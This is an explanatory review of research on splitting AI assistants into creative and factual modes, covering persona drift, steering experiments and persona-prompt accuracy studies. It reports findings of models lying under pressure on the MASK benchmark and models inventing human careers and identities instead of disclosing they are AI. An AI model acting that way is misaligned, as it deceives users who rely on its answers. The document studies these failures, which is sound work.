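# Separate creative and factual modes as a safeguard against fabrication by AI assistants

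## What mode separation is and which failures it targets

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use the same assistant for creative writing and for factual questions. Mode separation divides this use into declared modes, typically a creative one and a factual one, with a different expectation of truth in each. It is intended to keep invented material out of answers that users mean to rely on.

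For example, a novelist writing a book set in 1870s London has the assistant play a physician of the period. The physician prescribes laudanum, a tincture of opium, for a cough, names the hospital where he trained, and boasts of thirty years in practice. Then, in the same chat, the novelist asks what dose is safe today.

### Invention, leakage and misread fiction

Nothing has gone wrong before that last question. The model invented the hospital and the thirty years at her request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, gives a similar example. A user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the approved reply supplies an unemployment rate from a Ministry of Finance, because "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) supports the same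 conclusion by separating sincere assertions, which put a claim forward as true, from performative ones, which both speakers know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, so a model that plays a role on request does not violate them.

The reply to the dose question might give a figure from Victorian practice as though it were current, or support a modern figure with a guideline that does not exist. Either error would be leakage, in which invention suited to creative work carries over into an answer meant as fact. The novelist wanted a fact, but her wording was ambiguous. "Today" could mean the physician's time, and nothing in the question shows that she has stopped talking to him.

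Now suppose the physician replies in character that he has given the same dose to hundreds of patients and never lost one. This is fine as dialogue, but it becomes dangerous if the novelist takes it for a report of real clinical experience. That failure is misread fiction. Anthropic's definition of a performative assertion requires both parties to know that it is one, and here the novelist does not.

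Leakage is a fault in the output, so declaring a factual mode prevents it only if the declaration changes what the model writes. Misread fiction happens when the user misunderstands the output, and a visible label could prevent that without changing the text, provided the user notices the label. Evidence that a mode prevents one of these failures is therefore weak evidence that it prevents the other.

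In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) assigned professional roles such as neurosurgeon to sixteen open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and asked them how they had acquired their knowledge. When the models had no role, or only that of an AI assistant, 99.8 to 99.9 percent of answers acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that they came from an AI. Under the professional roles, an average of 36.2 percent did, and some answers invented careers like the physician's, recounting medical school and surgical residencies.

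When Diep changed "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" in the neurosurgeon's instructions, disclosure fell from 22.7 to 12.4 percent. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2 percent, while an instruction to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised it to 66.6 percent. Perhaps the roleplay label made the models stay in role more firmly, which is reasonable inside a story but doesn't help a reader who has missed the label. Diep counted acknowledgments in the models' answers and did not measure what users believed, so the experiment shows how often models produce fiction that users could mistake for fact, not how often users make that mistake.

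Fiction is a large part of what people do with these systems. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. Over a third contained some form of fiction, including role-play. Heavy users account for much of it, so the figure does not mean that over a third of users engage in fiction. It also does not show how many of those conversations turned to a question of fact, as the novelist's did.

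### How a character gets into the answer

A persona is a character or role that instructions assign to a model or that the model slips into. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that, before the user types anything, the developer starts the conversation with a text describing the model's role. The model then continues the whole text in the way that best fits the description. Such standing instructions are now called a system prompt, and many products let users add their own. If no one sets another role, the model shows its default assistant persona, the helpful AI character that its developer has trained into it.

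On this account, the default persona is itself a role, and a fairly thin description holds it in place. Shanahan and colleagues argue that as a conversation grows, its content extends or overwrites the opening description, and the role changes accordingly. After forty exchanges with a Victorian physician, much of the text in front of the model is about a Victorian physician, and the novelist's question about today's dose is one line at the end. Shanahan and colleagues analyze models before the later training that shapes commercial assistants, and they say it is unclear how that training affects their account.

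In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closest to testing a character like the physician. They had models play historical figures and compiled statements that each figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. A model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. Yet system prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on their internal representation of truth. This is mildly encouraging for the novelist, since it suggests that the model can still retrieve the modern answer.

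The form of the fiction may also matter. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the internal signals separating true from false statements shifted strongly after conversations in which the model played a role, and much less after it wrote an openly fictional story. The comparison used only a couple of story conversations and measured internal signals, so it doesn't show that role-play makes later answers less reliable. But it gives some reason to think that playing the physician carries more risk of leakage than writing a chapter about him.

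### Inaccurate answers and dishonest ones

"Hallucination" is the usual word for false output, but researchers define it differently. Broadly, it means a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count any answer that differs from the reference answer to a quiz question. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, uses it for content that comes from the model's general store of patterns but is presented as if evidence supported it. Fabrication here has a narrower meaning than a wrong answer. It is invented content presented as fact, such as a nonexistent guideline, a career the speaker never had or an action that never took place. If a model repeats a wrong date from a web page, that is a hallucination by the quiz standard but not a fabrication, because the model didn't invent the date. The quiz standard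 also needs care, because a correct answer can fail to match when the reference list lacks its wording (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026).

An accuracy failure is a mismatch between the answer and the world, while an honesty failure is a mismatch between the answer and what the model otherwise holds to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood and record its statement. The model lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to believe the statement. A false belief on its own counts only as inaccuracy.

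Accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models available in early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). They also argue that many tests presented as measures of honesty measure accuracy instead. The same criticism applies to most research relevant to mode separation, which scores answers as right or wrong without checking whether the model had a better answer available.

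Fiction complicates the honesty measure. Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play out of *MASK* because a false line in a play deceives nobody, but the benchmark may still have this problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that larger, newer models, when asked, generally found most of its scenarios unconvincing. If a model treats the test as a writing exercise, researchers may be scoring fiction as a lie.

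The comparison between S and B is the part the novelist can use. She can ask the dose question again in a new chat without the physician character. If that answer is also wrong, the model lacks the knowledge, and moving the physician to a separate mode won't supply it. If the new answer is right and the first was wrong, the role-play probably caused the error, and separating the modes could help.

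A single comparison can mislead, however, because rewording the instructions can also change an answer. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and reworded the instructions around them. Some answers became wrong, under persona prompts and even under prompts that demanded the truth. One small model gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the instructions asked for meticulous accuracy. The researchers call such errors "dishonest", which seems too strong because, although the model had the right answer and failed to produce it, nothing suggests an intent to deceive.

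Much false output has nothing to do with characters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance, as an exam does when a blank answer scores zero. If that is right, a factual mode that only stops the model from playing characters such as the physician would not stop the guessing. It would also have to make abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know") acceptable.

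### Where the user can draw the line

The simplest place to separate the modes is the prompt. The novelist can write "leave the story now and answer as a matter of fact", or put a standing rule in the system prompt that defines both modes. This takes little effort, but the whole story stays in the model's context. She can also keep separate chats for the book and for research, so that the physician's lines aren't in the context when she asks about the dose (unless the product has a memory that carries material between chats). Or she can use a switch if the product provides one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, once let users choose between creative, balanced and precise styles.

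A mode switch can change the assistant's instructions, its sampling settings, its access to sources and the model itself. New instructions have roughly the same effect as instructions the novelist could type herself. Access to sources lets the assistant look up a current dosing guideline instead of relying on what it learned in training. A different model may know more. If a switch improves the answers, the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with separating the modes, and adding a search engine to an assistant without separate modes might have worked as well.

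The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. Temperature *T* changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Two candidates at 80 and 20 percent become about 94 and 6 at *T* = 0.5, and about 67 and 33 at *T* = 2. A low temperature makes the output more predictable, but it adds no knowledge. If the Victorian dose is the most probable continuation, the model will give it almost every time at a low temperature.

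In research on this kind of randomness, "mode" has a meaning unrelated to creative and factual modes. In statistics, the mode of a distribution is its most likely value, and "mode collapse" is the loss of variety when a trained model keeps producing outputs close to that value.

### The causal question

Does declaring a mode lower the rate of fabrication in answers meant as fact, compared with using one undivided assistant, and how much does it increase withheld answers or reduce creative quality?

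To test mode separation fairly, an experimenter would ideally assign many creative chats at random to three groups, using the same model and the same factual questions in each. The first group would continue to a factual question with no marker, the second would switch to a declared factual mode, and the third would move to a fresh chat. Checkers who did not know which group an answer came from would then look for fabrications. Most of the published evidence covers only part of this design. For instance, a test of persona prompts on quiz questions has a character but no earlier story and no declared return to fact.

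Withheld answers need to be measured separately, because a mode that refuses every question never fabricates. Two figures are enough: coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and the false-answer rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. For example, an undivided assistant might answer all of 100 questions and get 20 wrong, while a factual mode answers 70 of them and gets 7 wrong. The false-answer rate halves from 20 to 10 percent, but coverage drops from 100 to 70 percent. If the mode changed only which questions it declined, it withheld 13 wrong answers and 17 right ones. That trade-off is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. OpenAI's general ranking favours caution, since it places giving no answer above giving a wrong one, whether hedged or confident.

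The mix of questions in a test can make a cautious mode look better than it is. Hintsanen tested GPT-4o on 50 items, and abstaining was the correct response to 40 of them. Instructing the model to abstain where evidence was insufficient cut unwarranted answers from 30 percent of the 50 items to none, and the model wrongly declined only one question. That was one of just ten answerable questions, however, and a novelist checking period details presumably asks mostly answerable questions.

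An undivided assistant uses one set of habits for both fiction and factual answers, so reducing fabrication can also affect creative quality. Some studies of model internals find that creativity and false answers share internal directions, so suppressing falsehoods everywhere might also make the fictional physician less vivid. Separation could in principle prevent this by confining the caution to the factual mode. To test whether it does, an experiment would need readers to judge the fiction as well as experts to check the dose.

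## Evidence from inside models: persona, creativity and false answers

If the model uses the same internal mechanism to invent a hospital and to misstate a dose, the novelist has good reason to keep her creative and factual work separate. She also has reason to wonder whether telling the model to stop inventing will be enough. Researchers can look for a shared mechanism in open-weight models, because they can read such a model's internal signals and change them while it writes.

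### Changing a model from the inside

For each token, a model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the list, and MLP blocks add the results of processing each token by itself. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

Ablation disables one component to find out what it does. Write *a*(*x*) for what the component adds when the model reads a text *x*. Mean ablation replaces this with the component's average contribution over a reference collection of texts *D*:

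*a*(*x*) → *ā*, where *ā* is the mean of *a*(*x′*) over all texts *x′* in *D*

The component still adds its usual amount but no longer responds to the current text. If the model's stories then get worse, the component was helping to write them.

Activation steering leaves every component working and pushes the residual stream in a chosen direction. Researchers collect two sets of outputs that differ in one trait, such as creative and plain stories. They average the residual stream at one layer over each set and subtract:

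*v* = mean(creative) − mean(plain)

Then, while the model writes something else, they add a multiple of *v* to the residual stream *h* at every token:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* pushes the model toward creative writing and a negative *α* pushes it away. Since *v* is the average difference between the two sets, setting *α* = 1 pushes the model by exactly that amount.

### Creativity and wrong answers

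In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used both techniques on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Earlier studies of model outputs had found that creativity and hallucination tend to rise and fall together, and Glazer and colleagues wanted to know whether they share one internal cause.

They first ablated components one at a time while the models wrote stories for two benchmarks. In one, the model writes up to five sentences from three cue words and is scored on "surprise", the average difference in meaning between consecutive sentences. In the other, the model writes under increasingly detailed constraints, and GPT-4 judges the creativity of the result. The ten components whose ablation reduced creativity most across both benchmarks formed the "creativity-critical" set.

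Next they ablated the same components while the models answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 2,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Several of the ten ablations raised accuracy by far more than ablating 200 randomly chosen components typically did. With one attention head ablated, Llama correctly identified the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo. The models always gave their most probable answer, so a lower temperature can't explain the gain. Answers stayed about the same length, and the ablated models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

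This is good evidence that some components that help with stories also produce wrong answers, but weaker evidence about creativity as a whole, because Glazer and colleagues show results only for those of the ten that beat the random components. Some of the corrected answers also weren't invented facts in the first place. When asked in which decade Parliament created the New Model Army, Qwen answered "1645" at first and "1640s" after an ablation. The first answer had the right year in the wrong format, but the scoring counts it as a hallucination.

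The steering experiment used 50 sets of cue words, with two prompts for each set. For "petrol, diesel, pump", the creative prompt ruled out a story about filling a vehicle at a petrol station, while the plain prompt called for a straightforward story. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt gave a creativity direction, which the researchers added while the models answered TriviaQA questions.

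| Steering strength *α* | Llama: correct answers | Llama: story surprise | Qwen: correct answers | Qwen: story surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from creativity) | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 (no steering) | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 (toward creativity) | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Positive steering may have lowered accuracy simply by damaging the model, since at +2 Qwen lost 11 points of accuracy while its stories became only about 5 percent more surprising. Damage can't easily explain the gains under negative steering, because a damaged model shouldn't get more trivia right. In Llama, however, nearly all of that gain appears at the strongest negative setting, and at −1.5 its accuracy was 50.2 percent, the same as with no steering.

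Glazer and colleagues also built a hallucination direction by asking each model 500 TriviaQA questions and subtracting the average activation for correct answers from the average for wrong ones. Its cosine similarity with the creativity direction was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means two directions coincide, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite.

As a control, the researchers made a direction for positive against negative sentiment in film reviews. In Llama it was close to perpendicular to the other two directions, with a similarity of −0.07 to creativity and −0.13 to hallucination. In Qwen the figures were −0.46 and −0.39, so a supposedly unrelated trait overlaps with both. This weakens the control but doesn't overturn the result. By a simple geometric calculation, removing the sentiment component from both Qwen directions would still leave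 a similarity of about 0.69 between them.

It is less clear what the shared direction represents. Wrong trivia answers may often involve obscure names, and creative stories use unusual words, so part of the overlap could reflect unfamiliar text. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *The Geometry of Lies*. They used the same subtraction to build directions from deceptive and honest characters, hoping to detect models that deny knowing something they know. But when a lie and an honest denial used the same words, their main directions did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen, because they mostly reflected the wording of a denial. Glazer and colleagues partly answer this worry, since their direction changed how many answers were right, and a direction that only tracked vocabulary would have no obvious reason to do that.

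The guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe may have a different internal cause. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Anthropic found features in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to familiar names and suppress a default refusal to answer. If such a feature responds to a name the model has little information about, the model will presumably answer anyway, even when it isn't writing a story or playing a character.

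### Moving away from the default persona

Trivia errors are some distance from the physician's thirty years in practice, which is an invented biography. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, come closer to that failure. They studied three larger open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had each play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Five system prompts and 240 questions produced 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer stayed in role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the suitable answers into a vector for that role. They did the same for answers given in the default assistant persona. The axis is then a subtraction of the kind used in steering:

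Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

One can compute such a difference for any two groups, so on its own it proves little. But Lu and colleagues also calculated the direction along which the roles varied most, without singling out the default persona. In all three models this direction was close to the axis, with cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The default persona lay near one end, on the same side as the reviewers and consultants, while bards and ghosts lay toward the other.

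The researchers then chose 50 roles that models usually play while still calling themselves an AI, and steered the models away from their default persona. When the unsteered Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. The steered Qwen said it was born in São Paulo. When told it was a debugger, the steered model introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about evenly, and Gemma more often invented nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

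These are persona-driven fabrications like those Diep obtained with ordinary prompts. Lu and colleagues also found that, with the role and question held fixed, the model's distance from its default persona affects whether the biography appears. They didn't test whether a steered model also gets more facts wrong, so it might call itself Alex Carter and still give the right dose. Neither team compared the Assistant Axis with the creativity direction, so leaving the default persona and becoming more creative could be different changes in the model.

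A finer-grained study of Gemma 3 4B, *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found something close to a switch for what the researchers call "Immersive Simulation Mode". They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's residual stream into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing. Two features seemed to govern the mode. One of them was active in 7.7 percent of the default assistant's replies, in 91 to 100 percent of replies in character, depending on the character, and in every story a user requested. Suppressing both features made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray a character, often with an introductory remark first.

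This is the most encouraging internal evidence for declared modes, since ordinary requests turned the features on and they mostly stayed off in ordinary chat. However, the second feature was active in up to 23 percent of default replies when the user expressed stress, although nobody had asked for a character, and some of those replies took on a theatrical tone with stage directions. Danilov and colleagues measured the manner of the replies but not their accuracy, so the features may affect how vividly the model writes without affecting what it gets wrong.

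### Drift during a conversation

The novelist's trouble starts after many exchanges, so steering on single prompts reveals little about it. Lu and colleagues therefore tracked the three models through conversations of up to 15 turns with a second AI model playing the user, running 100 conversations in each of four domains. Coding and writing conversations stayed near the default persona. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI drifted well away from it, even though no one had assigned a character.

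The result for writing depends on the kind of request. When the researchers grouped user messages by their effect, they found that editing requests, technical questions and practical how-to questions kept a model near its default, while requests to inhabit a specific voice, such as one asking for a text to be "rougher, more ironic", moved it away. Having the assistant tighten the novelist's chapter is therefore probably safer than having it speak as the physician, but a product with a single "creative" mode would treat the two alike.

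The finding about coding may not hold for longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers long sessions in which models work on code as agents. It reports drift across 23 models from 10 organizations, with substantial drift in some. Both findings can be right, because *ContextEcho* scored the models' replies and did not measure their activations. A model might sound less like its usual self while moving little along the axis.

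Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning, then used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis and how far that was from its previous reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but only 10% of the variation in the change. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, a plainly practical question from the novelist about the dose should be enough to bring back the default persona.

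The regression doesn't quite establish this. It pools messages about debugging with messages about grief, and a message about grief usually comes in a conversation that has been about grief for some time. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on what came before. To separate the influence of the message from that of the earlier conversation, one would have to put the same question at the end of different conversations, as in the novelist's case.

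One of their case studies comes closer. Qwen was playing an information broker, and a question about its background moved it further from the default. Requests for explanations moved it back, but it took several explanations to return it to its normal range. This is a single conversation, but it suggests that one factual question may not be enough to end a role.

Developers with access to a model's internals can also use activation capping, which raises the model's position on the axis to a fixed minimum whenever it falls below that level.

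### Whether words can do the work of steering

The argument for separate modes follows from the steering results. If pushing a model toward creativity reduces its correct answers and pushing it away increases them, no single setting is best for both the physician and the dose. Glazer and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that future models separate creative and factual modes. They mention sending requests to different parts of a model, framing the task in the context, and changing the training. They tested none of these, and framing is the only one available to a chat user.

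Their own experiment also gives a reason to doubt that framing will be enough. The trivia prompts told the model to answer with a single word or phrase, and they contained no story and no character to play. The model was in effect already in a factual mode, yet the creativity-linked components were still making it get some answers wrong. Declaring a factual mode would have to suppress components that stayed active even when the question was plainly factual.

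However, the creativity direction itself came from prompts. It is the average difference between the effects of two instructions, so a steering strength of −1 reverses a shift that a prompt had produced. At that strength, accuracy rose by 0.9 points in Llama and 4.5 points in Qwen. Prompts can evidently shift a model that far when it writes stories, but the experiment did not test whether "answer as a matter of fact" has a similar effect when it answers questions. Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off structural and not an artifact of prompting, but that claim goes beyond their evidence because they did not compare prompts.

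Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of how the two kinds of control combine. On their account, a model holds something like a degree of belief that a concept *c*, such as a certain persona, applies to the current text *x*. By Bayes' rule, with *c′* for the alternative:

log [*p*(*c*|*x*) / *p*(*c′*|*x*)] = log [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c′*)] + log [*p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*|*c′*)]

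The left side is the log odds that the persona applies. Steering changes the first term on the right, the model's starting inclination, while the text of the conversation changes the second by supplying evidence, and the two effects add up. Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Glazer and colleagues used, by showing it up to 128 examples of a persona's answers while steering it at various strengths. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior.

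If the theory extends to novels, a written instruction can in principle do what steering does, but it has to outweigh the text already in the chat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forty exchanges with the physician have raised the log odds of staying in character to 4, a probability of 98 percent. An instruction that lowered the log odds by 3 would leave them at 1, which is still 73 percent. One that lowered them by 6 would bring them to −2, or 12 percent. A declaration of factual mode could therefore seem useless after a long role-play and work almost completely after a shorter one. Starting a new chat removes the evidence for the physician, so there is no earlier role-play to outweigh. But extending the theory to novels is a large step, because Bigelow and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no questions about personality, with many examples and no explicit instruction to change modes.

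A return to the default persona would help the novelist only if the model also went back to answering factual questions correctly, and that seems to depend on whether the question is about the topic of the role-play. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Gemma 3 27B answered 99 percent of general factual questions correctly with no earlier conversation, and 95 percent after one in which it had played a believer in the spiritual power of chakras. On questions about chakras, its accuracy fell from 78 percent to zero. The conversation was extreme and ended with the model describing itself as a god. Still, a question about laudanum after an hour of role-play with a Victorian physician is also on the topic of the role-play, which is where Gemma's accuracy fell most.

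The changes were also reversible. When the model voiced both sides of an argument about machine consciousness, its internal signals for true and false flipped with each change of speaker. When it criticized its own claims about chakras in a further exchange, the signals moved partway back. Text alone caused these shifts, without steering, which supports the idea that an explicit change of role can at least partly restore factual answers.

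Two other results from the same experiments limit what one can infer from Glazer and colleagues. Steering in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so steering that improves an isolated trivia answer might not help at the fortieth exchange. The internal changes were also weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one, so results from small models may underestimate how much a long role-play affects the much larger assistants that people use. Lu and colleagues studied larger models, but none was a frontier model, and all answered without the extended reasoning that many current assistants do first.

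How a model acquires a character probably matters as well. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompted characters barely disturb a model's representation of truth. They also had Llama 3.3 70B assert a historical figure's false belief, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Even after training on 300 examples of the character's speech, the model maintained the claim only 14 percent of the time, and it often withdrew the claim while staying in character. After a more intensive form of character training, it maintained the claim 62 percent of the time. A novelist who creates her physician character with a prompt can therefore reasonably hope that a direct challenge will make the model withdraw an outdated dose, but someone using an app built around a heavily trained character has less reason to expect that.

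## Experiments on persona prompts and factual accuracy

The simplest way to separate the modes is to drop the persona whenever a question is factual. A novelist who has the assistant playing a physician, for example, would put her question about laudanum to the plain assistant. Researchers test whether this helps by comparing a model's answers to the same questions with and without a persona in its instructions. Most have used expert roles, such as "You are a mathematician", because many users believe such roles make a model more accurate.

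In an early large test in 2024, Zheng, Pei and colleagues tried 162 personas and found no reliable benefit on factual questions. Dropping a persona is only worthwhile if the persona does harm, and later experiments test whether it does.

### Expert roles on knowledge tests

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six open models, five of which have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Of the twelve personas used, eight were experts, including a professional writer, a role-play storyteller, a mathematician and a software engineer, and four described a general manner, such as a critic's. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens to a description of about 150.

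The test of knowledge was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6 percent without a persona, 68.0 percent with the shortest personas and 66.3 percent with the longest. These figures are probably for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, because its accuracy without a persona is listed elsewhere in the results as 71.7 percent. The other four models with full results scored between 52.6 and 68.4 percent without a persona.

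Hu and colleagues tested open-ended answers with MT-Bench, in which another model grades replies to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the scores for writing, role-play, reasoning (by 0.40), science and engineering (0.60) and extracting information from a text (0.65). They lowered the scores for coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10). Each category has only ten questions, so the smaller changes mean little. Even the coding loss is smaller than the margin of error the researchers report for Qwen's coding score with the persona (±1.0).

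Mistral-7B's mathematics score fell from 9.05 to 6.10 when it played a mathematician, a loss too large to dismiss. The persona's full description calls it "a rigorous mathematician" who double-checks every calculation. One question was to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without the persona, the model calculated 35/36, because only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, totals less than 3. With the persona, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with a total below 3.

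Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling what it learned in its original training. This is a conjecture, since they did not examine the models' internal states. Two of their results fit this explanation. Longer personas lowered MMLU scores more, and personas also lowered scores more in models trained more heavily to obey system prompts. With the expert persona matched to each subject, Mistral lost 1.4 points, Qwen 2.7 and Llama-3.1-8B 22.1.

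Llama's loss seems to be a different problem, though. Its accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Hu and colleagues used their general "helpful" persona for these subjects, not a specialist one, and the same persona lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects by only 6 points. The researchers scored each question by checking which of the letters A to D the model assigned the highest probability, so a prompt that biases a model toward one letter can sharply lower its score without affecting its knowledge. Even deleting Llama's default system prompt, without adding a persona, lowered its MMLU score from 68.4 to 64.0 percent.

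Choosing the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question is not fabrication, so these results don't measure how often a role leads an assistant to make up facts. They do give the novelist a reason to doubt that a role adds expertise.

### A switch that applies personas selectively

Since personas seemed to help with some tasks and hurt with others, Hu and colleagues built an automatic mode switch called PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling). It requires no outside data, and they build it in five steps:

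1. For each persona, the model writes questions that would suit it.
2. The model answers every question twice, once with the persona's description in the prompt and once without.
3. The same model compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. The researchers train a gate, a small network that reads the model's internal state after the first layer and produces a number *R*(*x*) between 0 and 1 for a question *x*. It learns to give high numbers to questions on which the persona's answer won.
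5. They train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to reproduce the winning answers without the persona's description in the prompt.

When a user then asks a question, the gate decides which version of the model replies:

*R*(*x*) ≥ 0.5 → model with adapter; *R*(*x*) < 0.5 → original model

Qwen's gate was 68.8 percent accurate, a modest result given that always choosing the original model would have been right for 53 percent of its 600 training questions. Still, the gate turned the adapter on for only about 6 percent of MMLU questions, but for 73 to 78 percent of the harmful requests in safety tests, where a persona made refusals more likely. It learned to distinguish these kinds of request without anyone labeling them.

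The table compares each original model with the same model under an always-on expert persona and under PRISM. The sixth model is missing because its training was unstable.

| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: always-on persona | MMLU: PRISM | MT-Bench: original | MT-Bench: always-on persona | MT-Bench: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 71.7% | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 8.74 | 7.16 | 8.99 |
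| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.76 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 52.7% | 6.51 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 52.6% | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.81 |

PRISM scored higher on MMLU than the always-on persona in every model, but never higher than the original model. It keeps some of a persona's benefits for open-ended answers and avoids the loss of knowledge. An assistant without a persona would gain no factual accuracy from it. The last two rows provide little evidence about switching, because those models' gates sent 97.6 and 99.4 percent of questions to the original model. Both are reasoning models that other researchers had trained on worked solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

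The gate also contributes less to accuracy than readers might infer from the table. When Hu and colleagues removed it and left the adapter always on, Llama still scored 68.4 percent on MMLU, R1-Qwen 52.6 and Mistral 59.7. Only Qwen clearly needed the gate, scoring 67.4 percent without it. Llama and R1-Qwen, which had lost the most accuracy, apparently recovered it because the persona's description was no longer in the prompt. The novelist can get the same effect without training by asking her question in a new chat.

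PRISM has another weakness in its third step, where the model rewards the answer it judges better, even if that answer is false. In an earlier version, the model graded each answer separately. Mistral's grades favored its mathematician persona in 68 of 100 cases, even though that persona cut its mathematics score by a third. Hu and colleagues found that Mistral gave longer answers higher grades, so they introduced the side-by-side comparison. The new method may still favor a long answer that cites an impressive but nonexistent reference.

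### How much any change of wording matters

A loss of three or four points should be compared with the effect of other rewordings of a prompt. Simhi and colleagues provide such a comparison in their experiment with reworded instructions. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, as a range across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Instructions | Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Wrong answers, Natural Questions |
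|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, realistic requests | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Demands for truth | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona prompts | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |

The persona prompts raised each model's error rate by at most about 3 points over prompts that demanded truth, and Llama made slightly fewer errors on TriviaQA with the personas. The models also missed different questions under different kinds of prompt. For any two kinds, only 29 to 47 percent of the errors made under either one were made under both. Removing a persona would therefore correct some answers and make others wrong, with a small net gain.

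These personas also differ from the physician because they belong to the user, and the model isn't given a character to play. One prompt is in the voice of a shy student, another in that of an Australian who opens with "Crikey", and a third in that of a nervous grandmother. The experiment is closer to the novelist asking about laudanum in the voice of a Victorian patient than to the physician answering her.

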